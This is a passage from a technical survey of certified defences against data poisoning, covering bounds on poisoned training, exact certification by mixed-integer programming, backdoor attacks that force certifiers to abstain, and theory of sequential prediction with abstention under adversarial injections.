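The program clips gradients to a fixed interval during training, because an attacker who can replace examples with anything could otherwise give a single example an enormous gradient. Suppose the interval runs from −1 to 1, a batch has 100 examples and the attacker replaces two. Each replacement can change the sum of the gradients by at most 2, so the average changes by at most 0.04. With a step size of 0.1, each weight can shift by at most 0.004 in the first step. The ranges of possible weights usually widen in later steps, because the gradients then depend on uncertain weights.

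After training, the program calculates the range of possible scores for each label of a new item. It certifies the prediction if the predicted label's lowest possible score is higher than the highest possible score of any other label.

Sosnin and colleagues call such a prediction "certified stable", and "certified correct" if it also matches the item's known label. The second term therefore applies only to labelled test items. Unlike a correctness certificate, it does not mean that the program can prove a new item's label.

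The guarantee assumes that the initial weights, the order of the examples and the training settings are fixed and outside the attacker's control. It is also conservative, because the calculation lets the attacker choose the worst n examples separately for each weight and each batch, whereas a real attacker has to choose one set for the whole run. The ranges can become too wide to be useful, so the method works best with large batches and few passes through the data. It is weaker with many classes than with two.

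However, calculating the ranges is fast, typically adding less than twice the ordinary training time. On MNIST with flipped labels, after reducing each image to 32 features, Sosnin and colleagues computed certificates in a few seconds. They estimate that partition voting with 3,000 networks takes about 20 hours, although going by Levine and Feizi's own timings it would take about eight, plus the time to train the features. Partition voting had higher certified accuracy in every comparison.

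In a more practical test, Sosnin and colleagues trained a small network to separate normal retinal scans from abnormal ones, using trusted data that left out the rarest disease. They then retrained only its last layer on batches of 6,000 scans, half of which showed that disease and might be poisoned. Certified accuracy stayed above the original network's accuracy until the attacker could mislabel about 600 scans per batch, or 20% of the untrusted scans. Below that budget, a hospital could add the untrusted scans without the attack reducing accuracy on the test set below the original network's.

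If the attacker could instead alter the images, this guarantee no longer held once about 500 scans could be changed by just over 0.02 per pixel. When the attacker could alter scans after training, changes of only 0.009 brought certified accuracy below 50%, even without poisoning.

The method can also bound numerical predictions. For a network that predicts household electricity use, the limits on its average error remained informative even when the attacker could slightly alter all 10,000 examples in a batch.

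### Finding the worst attack exactly

Keeping a separate range for each weight loses information. In a test with 128 training points, ten weights and one flipped label, the ranges took 2.2 seconds to calculate and had a total width of 340. An exact method reduced the total width to 15 but took 54 minutes.

In *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming*, Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues (2026) extend the exact approach to the whole process, from the attack to the test results. They write this process as one optimisation problem, with a variable for each training example that is 1 if the attacker alters that example and 0 otherwise. Equations describe every training step and every test prediction. A general-purpose solver then looks for the alterations that cause the most test errors.

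Each attack the solver finds gives a lower limit on the worst-case damage, and its calculations also give an upper limit. When the two limits are equal, the answer is exact. If the solver stops early, having found an attack that causes six errors on 40 test points and proved that no attack can cause more than ten, then accuracy under the worst attack is between 75% and 85%, and the owner can rely on 75%.

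This accuracy assumes that the attacker uses one poisoned training set against all the test points. Levine and Feizi's certified accuracy assumes that the attacker can poison the data differently for each point, so the two figures are not comparable. The exact method also works for a single target, but the owner then has to solve a separate problem for each target.

The tests used only single-layer linear models and at most 320 training examples. On an artificial dataset of 100 points, the solver found the exact answer within an hour only for budgets of up to five flipped labels. There are about 75 million ways to choose five of 100 labels, and 1.2 billion ways to choose six. For larger budgets, the solver still gave a valid but less precise limit. Earlier methods based on ranges certified 0% accuracy in all these tests because the datasets were so small. The equations also cover multilayer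 networks, but Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues have not yet shown that a solver can handle these networks.

### Attacks that send items to the fallback

An attacker may try to cause abstentions, which send items to a fallback such as a person or a slower program. *Availability Attacks Against Neural Network Certifiers Based on Backdoors* (Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz, 2021) demonstrated this attack on certificates against altered test items. These certificates guarantee that no small change to an item would change its label.

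*Certifiers Make Neural Networks Vulnerable to Availability Attacks* (2023) describes an attack that poisons the training data so that the network behaves normally until an item contains a particular pattern, called a trigger. The certifier then fails on that item. In an earlier version of the paper, poisoning 1% of the training data reduced the share of certified items by up to 95 percentage points. The 2023 version reports that the attack could send up to 100% of items with the trigger to the fallback. The attack doesn't produce false certificates, and the owner won't notice it in tests on ordinary items.

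Lorenz and colleagues adapted existing defences against triggers, but these had little or no effect. *Degradation Attacks on Certifiably Robust Neural Networks* describes a related weakness that attackers can exploit without poisoning. Systems that check each item for a certificate also reject some harmless items, so an attacker can make a system less useful by slightly changing the items it receives.

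These experiments did not test certificates against poisoned training data. In partition voting, the effect of such an attack is limited because each altered part narrows the gap by at most two votes, so b changes lower a certificate by at most b. An item certified for at least 2b on clean data stays certified for b under any attack within the budget. If the owner has only the received data, the item needs a certificate of at least 3b, as with the agreement rule. The message with 38, 9 and 3 votes has a certificate of 14, so the owner can promise that no attack with up to four changes could have prevented certification at a budget of four.

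This guarantee does not help against an attacker who can change many more training examples than it covers. On CIFAR-10, a vote of 50 networks cannot certify any prediction against more than 25 changes, but an attacker who controls 1% of the training data can change 500 images.

Another response is to audit the abstentions. *Confidential Guardian* (Rabanser, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2025) considers a dishonest company that makes its model seem uncertain about some customers so that it can deny them service without openly rejecting them. An auditor checks whether the model's stated confidence matches how often it is right on a reference dataset. A cryptographic proof ensures that the company used its real model, without revealing the model's weights. The audit may miss poisoning by an outsider, because the reference dataset must include the affected items, and the auditor may not know the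 trigger needed to find or create them.

A sudden drop in coverage on live items, compared with trusted ones, would at least reveal an attack in progress. But the fallback still has to handle the extra items, and Lorenz and colleagues point out that with limited time or money this means less accurate answers or delays. If a review team can check 5% of a filter's messages and an attacker makes 20% uncertifiable, three-quarters of the uncertifiable messages are left waiting.

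## Prediction in a data stream when the clean distribution is known

So far, the learner has trained on a fixed set of examples and then classified new items. A spam filter in daily use instead classifies each message as it arrives, finds out the true label soon afterwards and then trains on the labelled message. An attacker who sends messages to the filter therefore chooses some of its test items and some of its training examples.

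*Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention* introduced a model of this situation. A true function h* in the hypothesis class labels every item, and clean items come from a fixed distribution. Each of T rounds has three steps:

1. The attacker decides whether to inject an item of their choice. If they don't, the next item is a random draw from the clean distribution, which they cannot see before deciding.
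2. The learner sees the item and predicts 0, predicts 1 or abstains.
3. The learner sees the item's true label.

The attacker can inject any number of items and can react to everything that has happened so far, but cannot falsify labels. The learner never finds out which items the attacker injected.

This model has two kinds of error. A mistake is a wrong prediction on any item, clean or injected. A clean abstention is an abstention on an item that the attacker did not inject. Abstaining on an injected item is not an error.

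*Tight Mistake—Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections* (Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) gives an example where these penalties make sense. A processor can guess which branch of a program will run next and start work on it early, or it can wait. A wrong guess wastes work, and waiting loses the speed-up when the program is ordinary. Waiting has no penalty when the program is malicious, because the processor runs no slower than one that never guesses.

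The two counts suit a spam filter less well if people have to check the uncertain messages. An attacker who injects 9,000 of 10,000 messages might send them all to the review queue without adding to either count. The owner also cannot count the abstentions on clean messages, because they do not know which messages were clean.

### A limit on the total, not a certificate

The guarantees in this model limit the total number of mistakes, but they don't ensure that any particular prediction is correct. If a filter is guaranteed to make at most 96 mistakes in 10,000 rounds and rarely abstains, nearly all its predictions are right, but any one of them could be wrong.

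The attacker may even choose which ones are wrong. The learners described below follow fixed rules, so an attacker who knows the true function can calculate how the filter would label any message and inject one it would mislabel. The limit only ensures that this works at most 96 times. That may be good enough for a processor, but not for a company that could lose a contract over one misfiled bid.

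In return, the owner doesn't have to assume a corruption budget, but still has to assume that the true function belongs to the hypothesis class.

### Why the learner has to be able to abstain

A learner that must always answer can fail even on thresholds. Suppose the attacker picks the true threshold at random between 0 and 100 and injects a message with a score of 50. The threshold is equally likely to be above or below 50, so any prediction is wrong half the time. If the message turns out to be spam, the threshold is at most 50, and the attacker injects a message at 25. By always injecting the midpoint of the range that could still contain the threshold, the attacker causes about 5,000 mistakes in 10,000 rounds, even though every label matches the true threshold. This requires scores that can be arbitrarily precise.

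A learner that can abstain can easily counter this attack with the rule of unanimous agreement, predicting only when every hypothesis consistent with the labels seen so far agrees. It never makes a mistake, and it incurs no penalty for abstaining on the injected midpoints.

It also rarely abstains on clean messages. Among the first n clean messages, only the nearest one on each side of the boundary could fall in the disputed range once the learner has seen all the others. Clean messages arrive in random order, so the latest is one of these two with probability at most 2/n. Injected messages can only narrow the disputed range. Summing these probabilities over 10,000 rounds gives fewer than 20 expected abstentions on clean messages.

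The same rule is useless for many other classes. For instance, if spam can arrive only during one unknown period of the day, the rule abstains on every new message as long as no spam arrives.

A less cautious filter performs much better. It predicts a label only if the nearest previously seen messages on either side of the new one, by time of day, both have that label, and otherwise it abstains. The two ends of the day count as legitimate messages. The filter can make only one mistake, on the first spam message, because that message shows roughly when the spam period is. Each end of the period then behaves like a threshold, so the expected number of clean abstentions in 10,000 rounds is below 40.

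This filter works because a mistake would reveal a lot. To extend the idea to other classes, the learner needs a general way to measure how much a mistake would reveal.

Even if the learner knows the clean distribution, it cannot rely on replacing the class with a finite list of hypotheses chosen so that one of them agrees with the true function on almost all clean items. Standard methods for finite lists make few mistakes without ever abstaining, provided some hypothesis on the list fits all the labels. The attacker can break this condition by injecting the rare items on which the true function differs from every hypothesis on the list.

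### Shattering probability

A set of hypotheses V shatters k items if its hypotheses can label them in every possible way. The shattering probability ρₖ(V) is the probability that V shatters k items drawn independently from the clean distribution. It equals the share of clean items in the disagreement region when k = 1, and it is zero when k is larger than the VC dimension d.

Shattering probabilities for larger k can reveal progress that the disagreement region does not. Suppose clean messages are spread evenly over the day, and the filter has received 99 legitimate messages that divide the day into 100 equal gaps. Let V contain every spam period that fits these labels, including an empty one. Periods in V still disagree about every new message, so ρ₁ is 100%. But V can shatter two messages only if they fall in the same gap, because a period that covered messages in different gaps would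 also cover a legitimate one, so ρ₂ has fallen to 1%.

A new message now arrives in the middle of a gap. If it is legitimate, ρ₂ falls slightly, to 0.995%. If it is spam, ρ₂ falls to 0.005%, because the whole spam period then lies inside this gap and V can shatter two messages only if they are in the gap on opposite sides of the new one.

The learner should therefore predict "legitimate". A correct prediction avoids an abstention, and if the prediction is wrong, the label cuts ρ₂ by a factor of 200.

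### Working down one level at a time

The 2023 algorithm applies this reasoning to any class of finite VC dimension d. It keeps the set V of hypotheses that fit the labels so far, and starts at level k = d. In each round, it does the following:

1. Calculate ρₖ for the hypotheses in V that label the new item 0, and for those that label it 1.
2. If both values are at least 60% of ρₖ(V), abstain. Otherwise, predict the label with the larger value.
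3. Remove the hypotheses that contradict the true label.
4. If ρₖ(V) is now at most 1/Tᵏ, move down to level k − 1.

After level 1, the algorithm switches to the unanimous agreement rule. At that point, at most a 1/T fraction of clean items are in dispute.

Each mistake at level k leaves the learner with the smaller of the two values, so ρₖ falls by at least 40%. This can happen only about 2k log T times before the level ends. Summing over all levels gives a total of order d² log T mistakes.

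Abstentions on clean items are rare because both values can be large only if the new item can be shattered together with many sets of k clean items. When the new item is also a clean draw, the probability that it can be shattered together with k random clean items is ρₖ₊₁ on average. The probability of abstaining on a clean item is therefore at most 5ρₖ₊₁/ρₖ, which the limits in step 4 keep to about 5/T. The expected number of abstentions on clean items is of order d, however many items the attacker injects.

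*Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention* conjectured that the number of mistakes need only grow linearly in d. The extra factor of d arises because the count of mistakes restarts at every level.

### One potential for all levels

Blanchard and colleagues proved the conjecture by combining all the levels in one number, which they call the weighted shattering potential:

Θ(V) = ρ₀(V) + βρ₁(V) + β²ρ₂(V) + … + βᵈρ_d(V).

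Here β is a positive number that the owner chooses, and ρ₀(V) is 1 as long as V contains at least one hypothesis.

For a new item x, the learner calculates P₀, the potential of the hypotheses in V that label x as 0, and P₁, the potential of those that label it 1. The rule is:

- If P₀ and P₁ are both greater than ¾Θ(V), abstain.
- Otherwise, predict the label with the larger potential.
- After a mistake, remove the hypotheses that gave x the wrong label. After a correct prediction or an abstention, leave V unchanged.

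The learner therefore doesn't need the true label of an item on which it abstained. The 2023 algorithm can also do without those labels.

**Mistakes.** The learner predicts only if the smaller potential is at most ¾Θ(V). After a mistake, it keeps the hypotheses with the smaller potential, so Θ falls by at least a quarter. At the start, Θ is at most 1 + β + … + βᵈ, which is no more than (1 + β)ᵈ. It can never fall below 1, because the true function always stays in V and keeps ρ₀ at 1. The number of mistakes is therefore at most

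d log(1 + β) / log(4/3).

This limit holds for every sequence of items, not just on average.

**Clean abstentions.** Take any set A of k items. If the hypotheses that label x as 0 shatter A, or those that label it 1 do, then V shatters A. If both groups shatter A, then V also shatters A and x together, because it can give x either label alongside any labelling of A. Averaging over random clean sets A and adding up the levels with their weights gives

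P₀ + P₁ ≤ Θ(V) + E(x),

where E(x) is the weighted sum, over k, of βᵏ times the probability that V shatters x together with k clean items.

If the learner abstains, P₀ + P₁ is more than 1.5Θ(V), so E(x) must be more than half of Θ(V). But if x is itself a clean draw, then x and k clean items are simply k + 1 clean items. The average of E(x) is therefore

ρ₁ + βρ₂ + β²ρ₃ + … + βᵈ⁻¹ρ_d,

which is at most Θ(V)/β, because each term is 1/β times a term of the potential. A non-negative quantity with an average of at most Θ(V)/β can exceed Θ(V)/2 with probability at most 2/β. Over T rounds, the expected number of clean abstentions is at most

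2T/β.

An attacker can inject items with a large E(x), but the learner is not penalized for abstaining on them. If the learner predicts wrongly on an injected item, the potential shrinks.

For thresholds, the potential is 1 + βw, where w is the share of clean items still in dispute. An item that splits the disputed range in half gives P₀ = P₁ = 1 + βw/2. These values exceed three-quarters of the potential only if w is less than 1/β, so the learner risks a prediction on such an item while the disputed range is wide and abstains once it is narrow.

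With β = 10,000, an attacker who keeps injecting midpoints can cause 14 mistakes. After those mistakes, only one clean item in 16,384 is still in dispute, and the learner abstains on every midpoint from then on. It can expect less than one clean abstention in 10,000 rounds. On thresholds, the rule of unanimous agreement makes no mistakes and has fewer than 20 expected clean abstentions, so it is the better choice if a mistake is much worse than an abstention. The potential is worth using for classes where unanimity is too rare.

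### Choosing β

A larger β makes clean abstentions rarer but allows more mistakes. The limits below are for T = 10,000 and a class of VC dimension 3, such as lines in the plane.

| β | Most mistakes | Most expected clean abstentions |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 48 | 200 |
| 1,000 | 72 | 20 |
| 10,000 | 96 | 2 |
| 1,000,000 | 144 | 0.02 |

Making abstentions on clean items ten times rarer adds 24 to the limit on mistakes. In the last row, the learner has at least a 98% chance of never abstaining on a clean item.

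With β = T, the learner makes on the order of d log T mistakes and abstains on at most two clean items in expectation. For thresholds, ERM already makes on the order of log T mistakes on a clean stream, so an unlimited number of injected items increases the number of mistakes by only a constant factor.

The improvement over the 2023 algorithm depends on d. For T = 10,000 and d = 3, the earlier algorithm's limits for each level add up to about 110 mistakes, while the new limit is 96. For d = 30, they add up to about 8,400, which is a very weak guarantee for 10,000 messages, while the new limit is 960.

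Blanchard and colleagues describe the d log T rate as optimal, but they prove lower bounds only for the case where the clean distribution is unknown. Computing the potential typically takes time exponential in d, and they leave open whether an efficient algorithm exists.

The owner also has to know the clean distribution, which is a strong assumption. The owner cannot simply estimate it from the stream, because the attacker may have injected most of the items. Without this knowledge, the total number of errors can grow as √T instead of log T.

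### When some labels are wrong by chance

Both algorithms can discard a hypothesis because of a single label, so one false label can remove the true function. Heinzler (2025), in *Adversarial Resilience against Clean-Label Attacks in Realizable and Noisy Settings*, studied thresholds when each label, on clean and injected items alike, is wrong with the same probability p < ½. The learner knows the clean distribution, and a mistake now counts only if the true threshold would have predicted that label correctly.

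Heinzler's learner abstains on disputed items and predicts elsewhere. It divides the disputed range into three parts that hold equal shares of clean items, and waits until

M = 16 log T / (1 − 2p)²

items have landed in the middle part. It then discards every threshold whose error rate on these M items is more than (1 − 2p)/2 above the lowest.

The middle part matters because the attacker can choose where the injected items fall. Wherever the true threshold lies in the disputed range, at least about half of the M items lie between it and one of the outer parts. Every threshold in that outer part disagrees with the true function on those items, so the learner can discard that part, which is a third of the disputed range. Items injected into the middle part only make this happen sooner, and items injected elsewhere cannot prevent it.

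Heinzler bounds the expected number of extra mistakes by one and the expected number of clean abstentions by a term of order log² T. The constants are large, so if 10% of labels are wrong, the bound on clean abstentions is about 5,600 for 10,000 messages, but only about 28,000 for a million.

The proof also needs a stricter cut-off. A threshold that differs from the true one on exactly half of the M items has an expected error rate (1 − 2p)/2 higher than the true one's. This difference equals the cut-off, so whether the learner discards the threshold depends on chance. Halving the cut-off and collecting a few times as many items fixes the proof and changes only the constants.

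The method also works if the probability of a wrong label varies from item to item, as long as it stays below a known limit under ½. Heinzler left the problem open for classes of higher VC dimension. The usual way to identify bad hypotheses from noisy labels requires a random sample of items, which the learner doesn't have because the attacker injects items.

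## Prediction in a data stream when the clean distribution is unknown

The owner of a spam filter usually has only a stream that includes the attacker's messages, and does not know the distribution of clean messages. For some classes this hardly matters, because the unanimous agreement rule for thresholds and the nearest-neighbour rule for a single spam period rarely abstain on clean messages, even though neither uses the distribution.

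For other classes, knowing the clean distribution matters a great deal. A learner given this distribution can identify items that clean data would rarely contain, and abstaining on those loses almost no coverage of clean data. Without the distribution, any abstention might reduce that coverage.

### Why every learner pays

Edelman and Goel found a class of VC dimension 1 on which every learner that doesn't know the clean distribution has a total expected error of order √T, counting both mistakes and abstentions on clean items. The items form a tree, like nested folders with a file hidden somewhere inside. Each item is a folder, labeled "yes" if the file is anywhere inside it, and each possible location of the file is one hypothesis. The VC dimension is 1 because two separate folders cannot both contain the file, and an inner folder cannot contain it unless the outer one does.

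For a stream of 10,000 rounds, the attacker hides the file 100 levels deep. At each level, the folder that contains the file has 100 subfolders, and the file is equally likely to be in any of them. The stream has 100 blocks of 100 rounds. Each item in the first block is a random subfolder of the outermost folder. Each item in the second block is a random subfolder of the first-level folder that contains the file, and each later block moves one level deeper in the same way. The attacker also picks one block at random to be clean. The items in that block are random draws from the clean distribution, and the attacker injects all the others.

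The stream looks the same whichever block is clean, so an abstention has a 1% chance of counting as an error. Predicting is no safer, because until the learner has found the subfolder with the file, each new subfolder contains the file with probability at least 1%. The learner therefore has an expected error of at least 0.01 on each of these new subfolders, whether it predicts or abstains. About 44 of them appear in an average block, or about 4,400 in the whole stream, so the total expected error is about 44.

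For example, a learner that always answers "no" for new subfolders makes about 63 mistakes, one in each block where the right subfolder turns up. A learner that abstains on new subfolders until it finds the right one makes about 44 clean abstentions, all in the one clean block. A learner that knows the clean distribution would make at most one mistake, because it could abstain on every subfolder outside the 100 clean ones and answer "no" for the clean ones until it found the file.

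The attacker in this proof fixes every injection in advance but injects 99% of the stream. Edelman and Goel think faster rates may be possible for some classes if the attacker is more restricted, although proving them would probably require new techniques.

A learner can make fewer mistakes if it abstains more. *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions* (Yu and Blanchard, 2026) gives a lower bound on its mistakes in terms of its abstentions. If a learner has at most A expected clean abstentions, some attacker can force at least T/(32A) expected mistakes. This attacker knows the learner's program and sends random subfolders of the folder that contains the file. All of them might be clean, so within about 2A rounds there must be one on which the learner is at least as likely to answer as to abstain. The attacker then chooses the file's location so that the learner has at least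 a one-in-eight chance of being wrong there, moves down a level and starts again. The attacker can repeat this about T/(2A) times in T rounds.

### Predicting when a mistake would settle a lot

Edelman and Goel also designed a learner that predicts only when a mistake would resolve a lot of earlier uncertainty. In the folder example, it gives each past folder a score of 1 if the other examples leave open whether the file is inside it, or show that the file is inside it but no deeper than that folder, and 0 otherwise. The potential is the sum of these scores.

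Suppose about 100 different subfolders of the same folder have appeared, all labelled "no", and a new one arrives. If the new one contained the file, the scores of all the others would fall to 0, so the learner answers "no". It abstains when a wrong answer would remove fewer than 100 points from the potential. Each round adds at most 1 to the potential and each mistake removes at least 100, so the learner makes at most 100 mistakes in 10,000 rounds, whatever the attacker injects.

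For more complicated classes, the learner scores every set of k past examples. The score of a set U measures how much remains uncertain about it among the hypotheses that fit all the other examples. If no score exceeds c, T rounds can add at most about cTᵏ/k! to the potential. A learner that predicts only when a mistake would remove at least τ therefore makes at most

cTᵏ / (k! τ)

mistakes.

Limiting clean abstentions as well requires the scores to have another property. Any m correctly labelled examples must include an example x and a set U of k others such that giving x the wrong label would either lower U's score by at least 1 or contradict U's labels. This must hold no matter which correctly labelled examples the attacker adds.

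In a large collection of clean examples, most then have enough witnesses that the learner will predict on them once it has seen the rest. Only a limited number are attackable, meaning that some set of injections could make the learner abstain on them. Because clean examples arrive in random order, the latest of i clean examples is attackable with probability at most that number divided by i. With the best choice of τ, the total expected error is of order T^(k/(k+1)), up to logarithmic factors.

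Single examples are enough as witnesses for classes of VC dimension 1 and for axis-aligned rectangles, which gives a rate of √T. *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention* had already reached this rate with a separate algorithm for each, and Edelman and Goel showed that their own method includes both algorithms.

### Halfspaces in the plane

Edelman and Goel first looked for witnesses in active learning, where some learners can ask for labels and also for which of two items has the higher score. The inference dimension of a class is the smallest k such that any k items include at least one whose label is determined by the labels and comparisons of the others. For a class with inference dimension k, the total error is of order T^(1−1/k), up to logarithmic factors. For halfspaces in the plane, where the boundary can be any straight line, k is 5 and the rate is T^(4/5).

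The learner in the stream only counts how many different answers are still possible for each small set of examples, and it never receives comparisons. A mistake is informative if it would have ruled out some of those answers.

Most of these comparisons are unnecessary. Suppose the filter has received a legitimate message L and spam messages A and C, and a new message B arrives such that C lies inside the triangle formed by A, B and L. If C is at least as far towards the spam side as A, that single comparison is enough to show that B is spam. If B were legitimate, C would be a mixture of A and two messages on the legitimate side, so it would lie closer to that side than A does.

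Edelman and Goel call such an answer a certificate. They define the certificate dimension, which allows any function with a fixed number of possible values in place of the full set of comparisons. Once the learner has seen one example of each label, any seven further examples include one whose label follows from the others and at most one comparison between two of them. The certificate dimension is therefore 3, and because each witness is a pair, the total error is of order T^(2/3).

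For 10,000 rounds, T^(2/3) is about 460 and T^(4/5) is about 1,600. But once the proof's constants and logarithms are included, the T^(2/3) bound is smaller than T only for streams of more than about a million examples.

An attacker who can add unlimited correct examples can still make this learner mislabel a chosen message, just as they can with a learner that always answers, but they may need to inject many examples. The learner's total error stays low if it labels most of those examples correctly or abstains on them.

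The method did not extend to three or more dimensions, where the inference dimension of halfspaces is infinite unless the data have limited precision or are separated from the boundary by a margin.

### AbstainBoost

Yu and Blanchard's algorithm, AbstainBoost, was the first to cover every class of finite VC dimension. It deals with the unknown clean distribution by trying every guess about which rounds were clean:

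1. For each small set of rounds, create a "weak learner" that assumes those rounds were clean.
2. Have it estimate shattering probabilities from the items in those rounds and run a version of the 2023 algorithm for known distributions.
3. Combine the predictions of all the weak learners by voting.

One of the guesses is correct, and the weak learner that uses it makes fewer than 5d² log(1/ε) mistakes and has at most 18εT expected clean abstentions, where d is the VC dimension and ε is an accuracy the owner chooses. An owner with enough trusted, unlabelled messages could run this learner without guessing.

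The 2023 algorithm relies on shattering probabilities as small as 1/Tᵈ, which are far too small to measure with a sample of fewer than T items. The weak learner instead uses the highest level k for which every shattering probability up to that level is more than ε times the one before it. Yu and Blanchard showed that a moderate sample is accurate enough at this level. The next probability, ρₖ₊₁, is at most about ερₖ, which keeps clean abstentions rare.

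The vote has to do nearly as well as the best weak learner, even though it is unknown which one is best. AbstainBoost drops any weak learner that has made too many mistakes and ignores each one's early predictions, so every learner with a vote has a long record and a low error rate. It follows the majority and abstains only if no learner with a vote makes a prediction.

Against an oblivious attacker, who fixes all injections in advance, AbstainBoost can guarantee mistakes of order T^(3α) and abstentions on clean examples of order d²T^(1−α), up to logarithmic factors, for any α from 0 to 1/3. With α = 1/4, both grow as T^(3/4).

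This left a wide gap between the lower bound and AbstainBoost's guarantee. When clean abstentions are of order T^(1−α), the lower bound on mistakes is of order T^α, while AbstainBoost's upper bound is of order T^(3α). With 1,000 clean abstentions in 10,000 rounds, for example, the lower bound is about 10 mistakes and AbstainBoost's upper bound is about 1,000, ignoring constants and the factor d².

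The algorithm is also far from practical. For d = 3, the analysis needs groups of at least 18,000 clean examples, more than the whole stream contains, and the number of weak learners grows exponentially with the size of the sets they guess.

### A potential computed from the stream

In November 2026, Blanchard and colleagues closed the gap for oblivious attackers by adapting their weighted shattering potential so that the learner can compute it from the stream.

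Simply estimating the shattering probabilities from past examples fails. In the ten-message sample with legitimate scores up to 40 and spam scores from 52, only the messages at 40 and 52 are "free", meaning that the other nine labels don't determine theirs. These two messages make up 20% of the sample. If the attacker injects 1,000 more copies of the message at 8, the free share falls to 0.2%, although the range of scores in dispute has not changed.

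Blanchard and colleagues therefore use a total instead of a share. They call a set U of past examples shattered if hypotheses that fit all the other examples can still label U in every possible way. For a history S, the potential is

Θ(S) = sum of β^|U| over all shattered sets U,

where |U| is the number of examples in U and β is a small number that the owner chooses. The empty set contributes 1. The 1,000 copies contribute nothing.

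For each possible label, the learner calculates what the potential would be if the new item were added with that label. It then predicts or abstains by the same three-quarters rule as before. Afterwards, it adds the item to the history with its true label.

Suppose β is 0.01 and 35 subfolders of the outermost folder have appeared once each, all labelled "no". The file could be in any one of them if the learner ignored that folder's label, so each contributes 0.01 and the potential is 1.35. No pair is shattered, because two separate folders cannot both contain the file. If a new subfolder contained the file, all 35 would be settled and only the new one would contribute, leaving a potential of 1.01. That is less than three-quarters of 1.35, so the learner answers "no". With fewer than 35 subfolders, it would abstain.

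A new example raises the potential by a factor of at most 1 + β, and a mistake cuts it by at least a quarter. Since the potential starts at 1 and never falls below 1, growth in other rounds must offset every mistake. With β = 0.01, offsetting one mistake takes at least 29 rounds, so the learner makes at most 334 mistakes in 10,000 rounds, whatever the attacker injects.

### Why random order limits clean abstentions

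The proof for clean abstentions uses exchangeability, which means that every order of the clean examples is equally likely. The potential does not depend on the order of the history. One can therefore analyze abstention on the latest clean example by counting the clean examples on which the learner would abstain if each came last.

The learner abstains on an example only if the shattered sets that include it account for a large part of the potential. A shattered set has at most d members, so however many examples the attacker has injected, the learner would abstain on at most about 2d/β of the clean examples so far if they came last. Each of the i clean examples so far is equally likely to be the latest, so the learner abstains on the latest one with probability at most about 2d/(βi). Summing these probabilities bounds the expected number of abstentions on clean examples by about (2d/β) log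 T.

Blanchard and colleagues removed the factor log T by giving older examples more weight in the potential, so the learner predicts more readily when a mistake would resolve an old uncertainty. For any 0 ≤ α < 1, setting β = T^(α−1) gives mistakes of order T^α and expected clean abstentions of order dT^(1−α).

The proof holds even if the clean items do not come from a distribution. An oblivious attacker could choose them, as long as the items arrive in random order.

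### The best possible trade-off

For some classes, no learner can improve on this trade-off by more than a constant factor. Blanchard and colleagues extended the folder example to VC dimension d with d separate folder systems, each with its own hidden file and all sharing the same clean block. If a learner has at most A expected clean abstentions, where d ≤ A ≤ T/32, some oblivious attacker can force at least dT/(1024A) expected mistakes.

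For T = 10,000 and d = 3, ignoring constants and logarithms, the two algorithms compare as follows.

| α in the new result | Mistakes | Clean abstentions, new result | Clean abstentions, AbstainBoost with as many mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 10 | 3,000 | No useful limit |
| 1/2 | 100 | 300 | No useful limit |
| 3/4 | 1,000 | 30 | 9,000 |

Reducing mistakes from 100 to 10 requires ten times as many abstentions on clean examples. Mistakes and such abstentions are equal in number when there are √(dT) of each, or about 173.

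The constants matter a lot for a stream this short. With β = √(d/T), the proof for the potential without age weights gives upper bounds of 563 mistakes and about 1,570 expected clean abstentions, compared with 96 mistakes and two expected clean abstentions for a learner that knows the clean distribution.

### Attackers who adapt

A spammer who can see which messages reach the inbox may choose the next injection based on what got through. The argument from random order then fails, because the spammer might have injected different messages if the clean examples had arrived in a different order. We can therefore no longer rearrange the clean examples while holding the rest of the stream fixed.

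An adaptive attacker can also exploit chance features of the clean sample. Any sample is unrepresentative for some sets of hypotheses, and the attacker can try to steer the learner towards one of those sets. Yu and Blanchard prevent this for classes in which the learner can reach only a limited number of sets.

The reduction dimension measures how many different sets of hypotheses can remain after imposing at most ℓ labels. Two sets count as the same if they allow the same labellings of the n items being considered. The dimension is D if, for every n of at least D, any n items give at most nᴰ different sets. For thresholds and 100 items, there are at most 5,152 sets, because the thresholds that remain always form a single range. With the number of sets limited in this way, a moderately large clean sample can be representative for all of them at once. The learner keeps ℓ small by discarding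 hypotheses only after its own mistakes.

The reduction dimension is at most 4p + 1 for axis-aligned rectangles in p dimensions and of order p²ℓ for linear classifiers. Yu and Blanchard used it to extend AbstainBoost to adaptive attackers. For linear classifiers in any dimension p, the extended algorithm makes on the order of T^(3α) mistakes and abstains on the order of p^4.67 T^(1−α) times on clean examples, up to logarithmic factors.

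Blanchard and colleagues improved this by making each guess much shorter. Their candidate learners, called experts, each use a short list of shattered sets instead of a whole clean sample, so there are far fewer of them. The main learner gives each expert a weight, halves it when the expert is wrong in a round where the main learner predicts, and raises it slightly when the expert predicts but the main learner abstains. The main learner abstains only when little of the total weight supports either label. For linear classifiers in p dimensions, it achieves

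mistakes of order T^α + p⁵ log⁵ T,

clean abstentions of order p⁵T^(1−α) log⁵ T.

The dependence on T is the best possible, up to logarithmic factors, because the lower bound for oblivious attackers also applies to adaptive ones. But the other factors are so large that, even in the plane with α = 1/2 and constants ignored, the bound on clean abstentions falls below T only once the stream reaches around 10²⁰ examples. Edelman and Goel's T^(2/3) bound for the plane also covers adaptive attackers and is useful for much shorter streams.

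It is still unknown whether a finite VC dimension is always enough to keep both kinds of error growing more slowly than T against an adaptive attacker, although Yu and Blanchard know of no natural class with finite VC dimension and infinite reduction dimension.

### When an abstention hides the label

If a spam filter puts uncertain messages in a folder that nobody opens, it never receives their correct labels, which theorists call censored feedback. This doesn't affect the weighted potential learner for known distributions, because it uses labels only after wrong predictions.

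The learner for unknown distributions normally adds every labelled example to its history. Under censored feedback, it sees only some of the labels, and its own decisions determine which ones. If it kept only the examples whose labels it saw, the argument from random order would fail. Blanchard and colleagues' version for this setting therefore stores every example but not its label, and uses labels only to discard hypotheses after mistakes.

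Which hypotheses remain still depends on the order of the clean examples, so the proof has to cover every set of hypotheses the learner might reach. The learner periodically restores all discarded hypotheses to limit the number of possible sets. For T = 10,000, d = 3 and β = √(d/T), it restores them about every 1,600 rounds.

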